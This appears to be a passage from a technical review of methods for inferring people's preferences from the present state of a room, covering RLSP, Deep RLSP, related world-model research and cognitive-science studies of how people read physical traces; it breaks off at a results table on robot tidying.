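where $\mathcal{F}(s_{-H})$ is the total of each feature that a person with weights $\theta$ would be expected to produce from the same starting point. If a feature appears more often in Alice's likely pasts than such a person would produce it, its weight goes up. If it appears less often, its weight goes down.

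*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which extends RLSP to larger worlds with neural networks, explains this with a vase. Suppose the robot currently guesses that Alice wants to break the vase. She doesn't break it in any of the pasts that end with it intact. But if the robot simulates her forwards from the start of one of those pasts, using its current guess, she does break it. This mismatch lowers the weight on broken vases.

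The same thing happens with the three trips. If the weight on going through the vase starts at zero and a detour reduces the reward by 1, an Alice who is indifferent to the vase would go through it on 2.2 of the three trips on average. The real Alice never did, so the gradient is $-2.2$. As the weight becomes more negative, the gradient approaches zero but never reaches it. A larger penalty always makes three detours slightly more likely, so fitting the weight to this evidence alone would increase the penalty forever.

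Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior, which makes large weights unlikely. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the inferred weight in the three-trip example is about $-1.3$. It is about $-0.9$ if the routes are equally long, and $-0.02$ if the extra walking needed to go through the vase lowers her reward by 5. The size of an inferred weight therefore reflects the strength of the evidence as well as how strongly Alice feels.

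RLSP has to correct for random outcomes. If Alice brushes past the vase and it happens not to fall, it survived partly by luck. Standard IRL can usually ignore this because luck evens out over many demonstrations, but RLSP observes only one state. Shah and colleagues therefore derived an exact gradient that uses what Alice could expect from each action, rather than what actually followed.

The robot then has two sets of weights, one inferred from the room and one from the task it has been given. RLSP adds them together:

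$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

In the ten-step example from the first section, suppose RLSP infers a weight of $-w$ on broken vases and the task has a weight of 1 on the purple door. The straight path earns $7\lambda - 9w$ and the detour $5\lambda$, so the robot goes round the vase if $\lambda$ is below $4.5w$. If $\lambda$ is too small, though, the robot may never set off, because the inferred reward favours leaving everything as it is.

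Choosing $\lambda$ is a weak point. Shah and colleagues tuned it separately for each method they tested. Lindner, Shah and colleagues see no clear way to set it, since it depends on the scales of the two rewards. In their tests in the same worlds, they gradually increased the influence of the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed. This worked because they knew that the task reward led to bad behaviour, which the owner of a real robot wouldn't know in advance.

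Shah and colleagues also tried centring the prior over Alice's weights on the task weights. This seems a more principled way to combine the two sources than adding them, and it performed about as well, though it was perhaps slightly less robust. But this prior assumes that Alice's own reward is probably close to the task reward. She has presumably given the robot a task because she wants something to change, so the task reward should differ from the one that shaped the room.

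### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, rooms made up of squares that a simulated robot moves between. For each world, they wrote a true reward and a task reward, and most of the task rewards left out something that mattered. They gave RLSP Alice's starting point and the state of the room when the robot arrived, then measured how much of the true reward the robot earned.

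They compared RLSP with three other methods. The first followed only the task reward. The second added a penalty for any difference between the room's current features and those the robot first observed. The third used relative reachability, with the inaction baseline and no discounting, to penalise the robot for making states unreachable.

| World | Task reward only | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
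|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full task reward | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, partial task reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

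The first world is the room with the purple door. Alice has walked to a different door without breaking the vase, so RLSP infers a negative weight on broken vases and the robot goes around the vase. It also infers a small positive weight on standing on carpet, because most of the routes Alice could have taken cross a carpet. The penalties also protect the vase, so this world doesn't show any advantage to inferring preferences.

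The second world adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with a penalty for changed features breaks the train immediately, because that stops the train's location from changing. RLSP puts no weight on the train's location. The train moves regardless of what Alice wants, so a preference about its location wouldn't help explain the state of the room. Relative reachability also avoids breaking the train, because breaking it is irreversible.

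The apple world has three trees and a basket, and the task reward is zero everywhere. The basket was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. From this, RLSP infers a positive weight on apples in the basket, a negative weight on apples on trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple. The last two weights are spurious, but the robot still picks apples and puts them in the basket, as the true reward requires. Side-effect penalties would give the robot no reason to pick apples.

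The battery world tests whether a robot can recognise a side effect that people want. A toy train stops after ten steps unless someone gives it a new battery, and nobody restocks the spares. There were two spare batteries when Alice started, and now there is one. In the harder version, the task reward covers only the purple door, but the true reward also requires the train to keep running. Both penalties count the use of the last battery as damage, so the train stops. RLSP infers from the running train and the missing battery that Alice wants the train to run, and the robot leaves the door just long enough to deliver the battery.

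However, RLSP gets this right partly for the wrong reason. It also infers that Alice dislikes spare batteries, because a wish to get rid of batteries explains the missing one almost as well as a wish to keep the train running. The mistake is harmless in a world where batteries are only used in the train, but in a real house it might lead a robot to throw out every battery it found.

The apple and battery worlds are the best evidence that inferring preferences can do something an impact penalty can't. The evidence is limited, since Shah and colleagues designed the worlds to show what RLSP can do and supplied a short list of relevant features for each. They are also unsure whether robots should pick up new tasks this way. A robot might start picking apples when Alice has asked it to do something else.

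### The vase that Alice never passed

RLSP fails in the last world because the vase is on the robot's way to the purple door but nowhere near Alice's shortest route from the bottom left corner to the black door. Alice would have had to make a long trip to break it, and she had little reason to do that, whatever she thought of vases. This case is close to the third row of the three-trip table, where the ratio was 1.02. RLSP therefore infers a weight near zero, and the robot walks through the vase.

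Shah and colleagues then repeated the test without telling RLSP where Alice had started, so it had to treat every state as an equally likely starting point. She might have started at the purple door, and the shortest route from there to the black door goes through the vase. If so, she could have broken the vase but didn't, so RLSP inferred a negative weight and the robot went around the vase.

Less information led to a better result, which Shah and colleagues describe as counterintuitive. They explain that a wider range of possible pasts stops RLSP from overfitting to the few that fit a known start. But in this test Alice did start in the corner. The robot spared the vase because of trips she might have made but never did, so this may not count as a success at learning what she wanted.

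In the other worlds, RLSP still worked when the start was unknown, but most of the evidence became weaker. In the ordinary vase room, many of the possible starting points gave Alice no chance to break the vase, so RLSP inferred a smaller penalty for breaking it. It no longer inferred a spurious liking for carpets, since many of the new routes didn't cross one. In the apple world, Alice might have picked fewer apples herself, because the basket might have held one or two before she arrived, so RLSP inferred less interest in apples.

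The two papers on RLSP differ on the far-away vase. In 2019, Shah and colleagues counted the broken vase as a failure. In 2021, Lindner, Shah and colleagues used the same world and said that an algorithm should learn nothing significant about the vase, and that theirs had correctly inferred very little. Both judgements make sense. Alice's behaviour contains almost no evidence about the vase, so the inference is correct, but breaking the vase is still a mistake because a robot with a weight of zero behaves as if it knew that she didn't care.

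RLSP can't distinguish between these two situations because it produces a single best guess for each weight. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples from the range of plausible weights, but they didn't test it further because it was slower and noisier in early experiments. A robot with those samples could recognize that it doesn't know what Alice thinks of the vase, and then either take the cautious route or ask her.

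The choice of features also matters. The vase feature counts broken vases wherever they are, so an intact second vase on Alice's route would have been evidence against breaking the far-away one too. If the designer had used a separate feature for each vase, the intact vase would not have provided evidence about the far-away one.

A robot can't infer some preferences, however many pasts it considers. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it contains oxygen in spite of what they do, so Shah and colleagues accept that RLSP wouldn't infer this preference.

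### How long Alice has been there

RLSP also requires an assumed planning horizon. To test the effect of a wrong horizon, Shah and colleagues varied it while keeping the robot's own number of steps fixed. They left Alice's starting point unknown because, with a known start, a wrong horizon often makes the observed state impossible.

The robot did worse when it assumed too short a horizon. If Alice has taken only one or two steps, she could have been heading for almost anything, and an intact vase is unsurprising. In the three-trip example, a robot that assumed a single trip would calculate a ratio of 2.7 instead of 20.

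When the assumed horizon was too long, the result depended on the kind of preference, but RLSP still correctly inferred what the robot should not do. A vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that someone has been looking after it, so overestimating the horizon makes the robot too confident that it should leave the vase alone.

For tasks, overestimating the horizon is more damaging. If Alice has picked only two apples in 100 steps, she can't care much about apples, since she had time to pick many more. In the battery world, the train was still running on its new battery, so Alice must have put the battery in very recently. With a horizon of 100, the only explanation was that she had waited until step 98. Few reward functions would make a person do that, and the robot's performance fell.

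At worst, a wrong horizon reduced the robot's performance to about what it would have been without RLSP, using the task reward alone. Shah and colleagues caution that this may be true only of gridworlds. People make long plans with many stages, and a robot that considers only the last few steps of such a plan might infer bad rewards.

For a household robot that mainly needs to know what to leave alone, it seems safer to overestimate the horizon than to underestimate it. RLSP also assumes that Alice's plan ends when the robot arrives, and a longer horizon doesn't fix that. If she is moving house the next day, RLSP could wrongly infer that she wants the packing boxes to stay in her living room.

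RLSP also assumes that Alice was equally competent throughout. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies an observer who watches somebody improve over time, without assuming that the person is nearly optimal from the start. It proves that the observer can recover the person's preferences to a guaranteed standard for some combinations of learner and algorithm, and that no such guarantee is possible for others. But that observer watches the learner act, whereas a robot that observes only a single state can't see which of Alice's choices came early and which came late.

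### The state as a choice

Jeon and colleagues later proposed a more direct reading, in which Alice has implicitly chosen the present state from all the states that the room could have been in. They give each state a value by averaging the total reward $r(\xi)$ over every past $\xi$ that ends there, with all pasts counting equally, and then apply the usual Boltzmann formula:

$$P(s^* \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \to s^*}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{s} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \to s}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

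This is similar to RLSP, but RLSP computes the probability of each past and then adds the probabilities, whereas Jeon and colleagues' version averages the rewards first and then turns the result into a probability. They point out that the two would be equivalent only if the formula were linear instead of exponential.

The difference can be large. In the three-trip example with two equally long routes, assume the vase can end up only intact or broken. Each trip can go either way, so there are eight possible pasts, and the vase breaks in seven of them. In RLSP, an indifferent person therefore leaves the vase intact with a probability of one in eight. In the implicit-choice version, both states have the same average reward for an indifferent person, so the probability is one in two. Since no probability can exceed 1, an intact vase can be at most twice as likely for someone who cares as for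 someone who is indifferent. In RLSP, it is 5.5 times as likely. More trips would strengthen the evidence in RLSP but would not raise the implicit-choice version's limit of two.

The implicit-choice version therefore loses much of the argument that an indifferent person would have broken the vase by now. But it puts the state of a room into the same form as other kinds of evidence, so a robot that has seen the room and received a correction and an instruction can multiply the three probabilities together, provided they are independent given the reward. In a small illustration with a rug and a goal, Jeon and colleagues found that the initial state narrowed down the possible rewards as much as a correction or an instruction did.

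It also shows that the robot has to know which states Alice could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. Different kinds of mistake affect the inferred reward differently, and some are neither helpful nor harmful on average. Such a mistake could arise with the far-away vase. A broken vase is a possible state of that room, but breaking it was not a realistic option for Alice on her way to the black door. A robot that treats it as one will wrongly infer that she chose to leave the vase intact.

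### Using the inferred reward

Shah has said that the inferred reward is meant to help prevent some bad outcomes and learn more about what people want without asking more of them, not to be a utility function for an AI system to maximise. One reason not to maximise it is that RLSP explains the present state as the result of Alice pursuing her preferences. Unless the robot has a good model of her mistakes, it will mostly infer that the room should stay as it is, and it can't do better than she did.

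An inferred reward is likely to rate the observed state above almost any other, so a robot that maximised only this reward would tend to do nothing. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in the doctoral dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. The bias is useful for deciding what to leave alone, and Shah argues that learning from a single state is particularly well suited to this purpose. But if Alice has been too busy to tidy her room, the inferred reward won't favour tidying it, and may penalise a robot for doing so at her request.

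Shah and colleagues suggest splitting the inferred reward into Alice's task, such as walking to the black door, and the conditions she respected while doing it, such as not breaking vases. The robot would keep the conditions and replace her task with its own. A single state doesn't show which parts of the reward belong to the task and which to the conditions. But if several people used the same room for different purposes, or if one person's tasks changed over time, the robot could look for what stayed constant. For example, people heading for different doors would all have walked around the vase.

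The robot could also ask Alice what to do when the inferred reward conflicts with the task. Shah and Krasheninnikov would ideally have it do this, and they describe adding the two rewards together as a simple heuristic for demonstrating the algorithm. In the dissertation, Shah builds the incentive to ask into the robot's objective. The robot has to maximise a reward that only the person knows, so it has a reason to learn from whatever evidence is available. It can form a first estimate of that reward by looking at the room, then revise it as the two interact.

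## Replacing hand-written features and known pasts with learned models

RLSP needs a complete list of states, the exact dynamics and hand-picked features, and nobody could supply any of these for a real house. Even a simple simulated robot has too many states to list. The Cheetah, a two-legged running robot that researchers often use to test reinforcement learning, has a state of 17 numbers for the positions and velocities of its parts. If each number could take only ten values, there would be $10^{17}$ states, and RLSP would have to update a probability for each at every step.

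Lindner, Shah and colleagues designed Deep RLSP to get around this. It samples a few hundred likely pasts instead of summing over every possible one, and it uses neural networks to learn the features and to infer earlier states from later ones. It still needs a simulator to predict later states.

### Sampling the past

A program can simulate the future by alternating between two models. A policy chooses an action, and a dynamics model gives the state that follows. Deep RLSP does the same in reverse. Given a state, an inverse policy $\pi^{-1}$ predicts the action that led to it, and an inverse dynamics model $T^{-1}$ then predicts the state before that action. Repeating this $H$ times from the observed state $s_0$ gives one possible past, with probability

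$$p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta) \approx \prod_{t=-H}^{-1} \pi^{-1}(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, \theta)\; T^{-1}(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The inverse dynamics model learns from recordings of random behaviour in the simulator. The inverse policy also depends on what Alice wants, since people with different aims reach the same place by different actions. Deep RLSP therefore trains an ordinary policy for its current guess at her weights, records what that policy does, and trains the inverse policy on the recordings.

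To improve the guess, it samples pasts backwards from $s_0$ and adds up their features. It then goes to the state where each past began, runs the current policy forwards for the same number of steps, and adds up the features again. The weights move in the direction of the difference:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-H}^{0} f(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-H}^{0} f(s_t)\Big]$$

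This approximates the exact RLSP gradient without the term that corrects for luck. Lindner and colleagues dropped that term because it takes a lot of computation and, they argue, averages out to zero. Almost nothing in their robot simulations is random, so leaving it out did little harm. It could matter more in a house, where more of what happens is random.

To illustrate one update with made-up numbers, suppose the robot in the vase room finds the vase intact and Alice at the black door. Its current guess at her reward has a weight of $+0.5$ on broken vases and zero on the door. It samples three steps backwards, to a state where Alice is next to the vase. The vase is intact in all four states of this past, and Alice is at the door in one of them. The robot then simulates her forwards from beside the vase. Under its current guess she likes broken vases, so the simulated Alice walks straight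 into it. The vase is broken in three of the four simulated states, and she never gets to the door.

The difference is $0 - 3 = -3$ for broken vases and $1 - 0 = +1$ for the door. With a learning rate of 0.01, which Lindner and colleagues used for their robots, the weight on broken vases falls to 0.47 and the weight on the door rises to 0.01. Deep RLSP then retrains both policies and repeats the process. As the weight on broken vases falls, the simulated Alice breaks the vase less often, and the updates shrink.

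If the sampled past had started across the room, three steps forward would not have brought her to the vase, and its weight would not have changed.

### Learning features without inferring them from the state

Lindner and colleagues explain that a single state contains too little information for one neural network to learn the whole reward, features included, from this gradient. The network could assign a reward of 1 to the observed state and 0 to every other state. This accounts for the observation very well, since an Alice with that reward would have headed straight for the state the robot found. But the robot couldn't use it to tell one change from another, because moving a cushion would lose exactly as much reward as smashing the vase.

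Deep RLSP therefore keeps the reward as a weighted sum of features but learns the features beforehand from other data. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns each state into a set of numbers and a decoder learns to rebuild the state from them. Lindner and colleagues trained theirs on 100 runs of random behaviour, without any labels, and used the resulting 30 numbers as features.

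But the features that help rebuild a state may not be the ones people care about. In the vase room, a door is just a location, and nothing in the data marks it as important. Lindner and colleagues did not expect an autoencoder to pick it out, so they went back to hand-written features for the gridworlds. An autoencoder could also miss an heirloom that never moves in the training data.

The training data can also cause problems for the inverse dynamics model. One test robot has to balance a pole, which falls almost at once under random control. The model learned what a balanced pole looks like only after Lindner and colleagues added recordings of an expert policy. In a house, random behaviour would also break the things the robot is supposed to learn to protect.

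### A horizon that grows

Deep RLSP is less sensitive than RLSP to a wrong planning horizon because its inverse models learn from many kinds of trajectory, rather than only those that begin where Alice began $H$ steps earlier. But this means Deep RLSP can't use information about where she started. For example, if Alice is walking out of San Francisco airport, knowing that she started in Tokyo should change the robot's guess about which flight she took. Lindner and colleagues tried giving more weight to pasts that began in plausible places, but it made little difference.

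Lindner and colleagues could choose the horizon to suit the training. Deep RLSP starts with $H = 1$ and adds a step whenever the updates become small, or after ten updates, until the horizon reaches 10. They found this gradual increase crucial. Each backward step starts from the output of the one before, so errors build up, and short pasts are easier to match with short futures. When they continued to 30 steps, the results got worse.

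Ten steps is about half a second of the Cheetah's movement. That may be enough to work out how it is running, but a robot that can look back only a few steps learns little from a vase that has stayed intact for ten years.

### What the simulated robots learned

Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on three simulated robots: the pole balancer, the Cheetah and a one-legged Hopper. They trained a policy on the true reward, took one or more states from its behaviour and gave Deep RLSP only those states. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored that policy on the true reward.

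For comparison, they ran generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a standard imitation method, which also received the action taken in each state and the state that followed. They also tried AverageFeatures, a much simpler method that ignores the past and uses the features of the observed state as the reward weights, so the robot earns reward for having similar features. The table gives scores from a single state, averaged over three runs.

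| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah, run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, episode ends on a fall | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, penalty for a fall | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

On the task of running forwards, Deep RLSP scored about a third as high as the policy trained on the true reward, but it was given only one state and was not told that the task was to run. The state did include velocities, which a photograph would not. With ten states, its score rose to 6,917. The Hopper learned to hop but kept falling over, so its score depended heavily on whether a fall ended the episode. GAIL scored well on the Hopper partly by standing still.

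The more interesting test used behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. An algorithm that discovers varied movements had produced one policy that balances the Cheetah on its front leg and another that makes it leap. From a single state of the balancing Cheetah, Deep RLSP learned a policy that balances on one leg and edges forwards, though the Cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell over. Leaping was harder to learn, as one state of a Cheetah in mid-air led only to erratic hops, and it took 50 states to get fairly close to the original. Lindner and colleagues judged these results by watching videos, because their attempt to measure how closely the learned behaviours matched the originals was inconclusive.

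The inferred rewards for these skills also became unreliable when policies were optimised heavily for them. They were good enough to guide the policies in the videos, which came from Deep RLSP's own limited training. But when Lindner and colleagues trained new policies on the same rewards for much longer, the balancing Cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips.

### When ignoring the past works better

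AverageFeatures beat Deep RLSP at running backwards, scoring 12,443 against 5,730. It still led with more data, scoring 11,616 against 7,588 with 50 states. At running forwards, the difference with one state was well within the variation between runs, and Deep RLSP scored higher with ten and 50 states.

The result that surprised Lindner and colleagues has a simple explanation. When a Cheetah runs backwards at full speed, its state includes that speed, so a robot that tries to match the state will also run backwards. Simulating half a second of the past adds mostly noise.

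AverageFeatures failed to balance the pole, and its policies looked nothing like either of the two Cheetah skills. The pole result is weaker evidence for Deep RLSP than it looks, because Deep RLSP's mean of 303, with a standard error of 299 over three runs, is what one good run and two complete failures would give. The Cheetah skills are better evidence, although this rests on videos.

The two methods were tested on objections only in the gridworlds. With hand-written features, Deep RLSP behaved as well as RLSP in all the worlds that RLSP could solve, and AverageFeatures failed in several. In the battery world, the robot finds one spare battery, so AverageFeatures rewards it for keeping that battery, and the train stops. To learn that Alice wants the train to run, the robot has to consider where the other battery went. In the vase room, AverageFeatures failed for a more trivial reason. The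 feature counts broken vases, and there were none, so its weight was zero. AverageFeatures would probably have protected the vase if the feature had counted intact ones.

AverageFeatures therefore works when the thing people want is visible in the state, as speed is. It favors keeping everything as it is, much like a penalty for differences from the starting state, so it can't distinguish a vase that people have protected from the dust that settled on it. Telling them apart requires a comparison with what would have happened if people hadn't cared, and the backward and forward simulations provide that comparison.

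Nobody has shown that Deep RLSP can make this comparison with learned features. The robot experiments tested whether it could copy a skill, and vases appeared only in the gridworld experiments. In their AIhub article, Lindner and colleagues described learning constraints such as "don't break the vase" as promising future work.

### Reading a snapshot

The closest successor, from cognitive science, is *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen et al., 2023), which models how people guess what somebody is doing from a single snapshot. An earlier method simulated people from possible starting points and kept only the paths that passed through the observed state. It discarded nearly every path it simulated, and needed over 300,000 per goal in a 7-by-7 grid.

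Chandra and colleagues borrowed a solution from computer graphics. A rendering program traces light backwards from the camera because most of the light leaving a lamp never reaches the camera. Their algorithm starts at the snapshot and traces paths backwards, favouring earlier states from which the person would have been likely to move to the current one. It then reweights each path to correct for this bias. It may stop at random at each step, so it can sample pasts of any length. Ten samples per goal gave results comparable to the earlier method's 300,000.

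This removes several of RLSP's assumptions. The horizon isn't fixed, and the snapshot can come from the middle of a plan, so a robot could allow for Alice being halfway through packing to move house. The algorithm also gives a probability for each goal instead of a single best guess, which would help in cases like the far-away vase.

In one experiment, someone spelling a word with lettered blocks has to leave before finishing. The algorithm infers the intended word and which blocks the person touched, and its answers correlated strongly with those of human participants. But it was built to infer goals, it checks every possible goal in turn, and it requires a model of how the world works. Listing the possible goals is manageable for six blocks, but a list of everything Alice might mind would be far longer.

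### Whether better world models have helped

Lindner and colleagues said in 2021 that good inverse models were hard to train, which might be a significant barrier in practice. They had also tried to replace the simulator with a learned forward model, but the resulting policies worked inside that model and not in the actual environment. They hoped that progress in learned world models would solve both problems.

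Forward models have improved a great deal. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained to play Minecraft entirely inside a learned model. In the real game, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of hour-long episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%, making it the first agent to find diamonds without practising in the game. The model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play, but with the players' actions for only about 100 of those hours, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as it did with the actions for all of them. This matters for learning about homes because video of people rarely includes a record of their actions.

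Models can also predict further ahead. *Deep RLSP* got worse beyond ten steps. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) shows robot simulations of 100 steps and reports that longer simulated runs led to better policies within the range it tested. Errors still build up, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that none of the remedies it reviews eliminates the problem.

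A harder problem is that inferring objections requires the model to predict the results of actions people avoid. Deep RLSP learns about the vase by simulating an Alice who breaks it, but recordings of careful people contain few broken vases. *AnyGoal* (2026) proves that a model trained only on one policy's behaviour can predict that behaviour perfectly while ignoring the action it is given. This also happens in practice. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) tested six models trained on expert demonstrations, and all of them got worse when given feasible actions that an expert would not take. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the errors, but it requires collecting examples of those actions.

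Video models also miss small physical details that decide what happens next. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu et al., 2026) tested eleven models on pairs of nearly identical images with opposite outcomes, such as a box resting just before or just past the point where it would fall off a table. The best model got both images right for 18.3% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model can score below chance because predicting the same outcome for both images always fails the pair. When given the outcome in advance, the best model drew it correctly for 73.7% of pairs, so its main difficulty was working out what would happen.

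The images contained the necessary information. A vision-language model, which gives written answers to questions about images, did much better on simulated scenes, and a coding agent that measured the image located the tipping point almost exactly. A future version of Deep RLSP might therefore work better if it measured the room and passed the measurements to a physics simulator instead of predicting the future as video.

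Progress on models that run backwards has been slower. A good forward model could in principle replace them by simulating many pasts and keeping those that end in the observed state, but that is the wasteful method that Chandra and colleagues replaced. *Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2023) and *Learning to Reach Goals via Diffusion* (2023) both train backward models, but these start from a given goal and learn how to reach it. *Looking Backward* (2024) notes that the first method depends heavily on the quality of its backward model and had been tested only in fairly simple mazes.

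The task is harder still in real rooms, because many different events can leave a room looking the same. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (Bacca, Conteras and colleagues, 2026) recorded 100 scenes in which people sat down, touched things, moved objects or spilled liquids, and tried to reconstruct how each scene had looked 30 seconds earlier. From an ordinary photograph, the reconstructed objects overlapped with their true positions by only 41%. Adding heat and ultraviolet images, which show traces of recent contact, raised this to 57%, and a model's description of the likely event raised it further to 74%. The reconstructions became much less accurate after about a minute, as the traces faded.

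RLSP requires realistic probabilities for the possible pasts, though not an exact record of what happened. A model that generates one plausible past doesn't supply those probabilities.

Better world models would also not solve a problem that Lindner and colleagues raised about homes with more than one person. Deep RLSP assumes that one person pursuing one reward produced the state. But Alice might keep a vase on a high shelf because her flatmate would throw it out. The vase's survival would then be evidence of both what Alice wants and what she has had to prevent, and Deep RLSP would attribute both to one imaginary person.

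## Reading preferences from how objects are arranged

Even without simulating the past, a robot can learn about people's preferences from how they have arranged their things. In a typical kitchen, the mugs might be together on a shelf near the kettle, and the bleach under the sink, away from the food. Photographs show this evidence well, and researchers have built software that uses it to decide where a household robot should put things.

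An arrangement of objects might show that someone acted, what they wanted or what they would object to. If mugs are lined up on a shelf, someone must have put them there, probably to have them within reach. But that person may not mind if a robot moves one of the mugs to a cupboard. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews how people draw conclusions from objects, and divides this ability into detecting that someone was there, working out what they did and explaining why. To avoid side effects, a robot also has to know what that person would object to.

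### Seeing that someone acted

In *Early understandings of the link between agents and order*, Newman, Keil and colleagues (2010) ran three experiments with infants and young children. They found that by 12 months, infants associated agents with creating order and inanimate objects with creating disorder. In experiments of this kind, researchers hide a scene behind a screen, reveal an orderly or disorderly result, and measure how long infants look at it, because infants tend to look longer at things they didn't expect.

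Newman also tested children aged four to six, according to Yale Scientific. Other researchers had already asked 306 children aged 3 to 11 whether wind, or throwing objects into the air, could make a set of objects more orderly or less orderly. *The Development of an Intuitive Understanding of Entropy* reports that even four-year-olds were sensitive to the difference.

People don't simply treat order as a sign of an agent, though. In *Entropy, order and agency*, Schachner and Kim (2018) showed 60 adults a staircase whose steps played musical notes. A curtain then hid the staircase, and participants heard five notes. They rated whether a rolling ball or a cartoon character called Fred had played them, from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred).

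When the notes on the steps were scrambled, people who heard a descending scale thought Fred had played it, with an average rating of 1.07. But when the steps themselves formed a descending scale, a ball would play that scale just by rolling down, and the average rating was −0.72. On that staircase, people thought Fred was responsible when they heard a jumble of notes, with a rating of 1.20. People were therefore considering whether the result could have happened without anyone's help.

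In *Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues (2021) built a model that uses a physics engine to estimate how likely a scene is to arise naturally. The less likely it is, the more strongly the model infers that someone was involved. Their results suggest that people consider how a scene could have come about as well as what it looks like.

A household robot would need the same knowledge. The wind can sweep leaves into a neat line along a fence, whether or not the owner wants them there. A half-finished jigsaw looks like a mess, but somebody has spent hours on it. If the robot protected only tidy arrangements, it would avoid disturbing the leaves but put the jigsaw back in its box.

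### Working out what someone wanted

People who know that someone was in a room can often infer what that person was doing. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) tested whether people do this by reconstructing what happened. Participants saw a room on a 7-by-7 grid, with one to three doors and a possible goal in each of three corners. A pile of cookie crumbs on the floor showed that someone had walked through. Participants judged which door the person had used and which corner they were heading for.

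The model considers every path $\tau$ the person could have taken. For an observed scene $s$, the probability of a door $d$ and a goal $g$ is

$$p(d, g \mid s) \propto p(d, g) \sum_{\tau} p(s \mid \tau)\, p(\tau \mid d, g)$$

Here $p(\tau \mid d, g)$ is the probability that someone who came through that door with that goal would take that path. The model assumes that people almost always take one of the shortest routes. The other factor, $p(s \mid \tau)$, is the probability that someone taking that path would drop the crumbs where they are. The person is equally likely to drop them at any point on the path, so this probability is one divided by the path's length, or zero if the path doesn't pass through that spot.

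Suppose there is only one door, and the shortest routes to corners A and B are both six steps long. If the crumbs lie on every route to A, half the routes to B and none of the routes to C, the three probabilities are 1/6, 1/12 and 0. The probability that the person was heading for A is therefore two-thirds, and for B one-third. Like RLSP, the model adds up possible pasts, but only for a short list of doors and goals.

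Across 23 rooms, the model's answers correlated at 0.94 with the average judgements of 40 people. The model also tended to be unsure in the same cases as the participants. A simpler statistical model, which used features such as the distance from the crumbs to each corner, reached only 0.49, even though Lopez-Brau and colleagues had trained it on the participants' answers.

In a second experiment, 40 other people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and corners in their drawings closely matched the first group's judgements, with a correlation of 0.89. In a third experiment, participants saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two people had been in the room. The correlation with the model was lower, at 0.76, and participants seemed to struggle most when they had to weigh one explanation closely against the other.

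These experiments compared people's inferences with a model's, not with what really happened, since nobody had walked through the rooms. They also tested only inferences about which door someone had used, what their goal was, what path they took and how many people had been there. Participants knew that the person was heading straight for one of three corners. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Social Representation of the Physical World* (2023), Lopez-Brau accepts that real goals and traces are far more complex, and that the model can't yet explain what people infer from something like a chewed pencil.

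Even young children can make somewhat richer inferences. Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *The Signature of All Things*, found that children aged four to six can infer what someone knew from a picture of the scene they left behind. For example, if someone left many drawers of a dresser open, they probably didn't know where to look.

The crumbs and open drawers are good evidence of what the person was trying to do, but the person didn't want either of them. They would probably be glad if a robot swept up the crumbs and closed the drawers. A robot can therefore work out what happened and still not know which things it should leave as they are.

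### Robots that put things away

Robots that tidy have to infer preferences from more realistic arrangements. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called PARSEC, for which 72 people arranged household objects in a simulated pantry, fridge, bathroom cabinet, dresser or display shelf. Each person arranged six different sets of objects in the same place, which gave 432 arrangements of 93 kinds of object.

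Ramachandruni and Chernova made each test by taking one of a person's arrangements and removing some or all of the objects. A model then had to put the objects back where that person had put them. It could see other arrangements by the same person and whatever was still on the shelves, but received no instructions. They created 110,000 examples by removing different objects.

Their own model, ContextSortLM, uses a 2023 version of GPT-4. It first writes rules describing each of the person's earlier arrangements, then combines them into one list that allows an object to have several acceptable places. It then uses this list and the current contents of the shelves to place the remaining objects.

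| Model | What it uses to infer preferences | Objects placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Earlier arrangements and current shelves | 59% |
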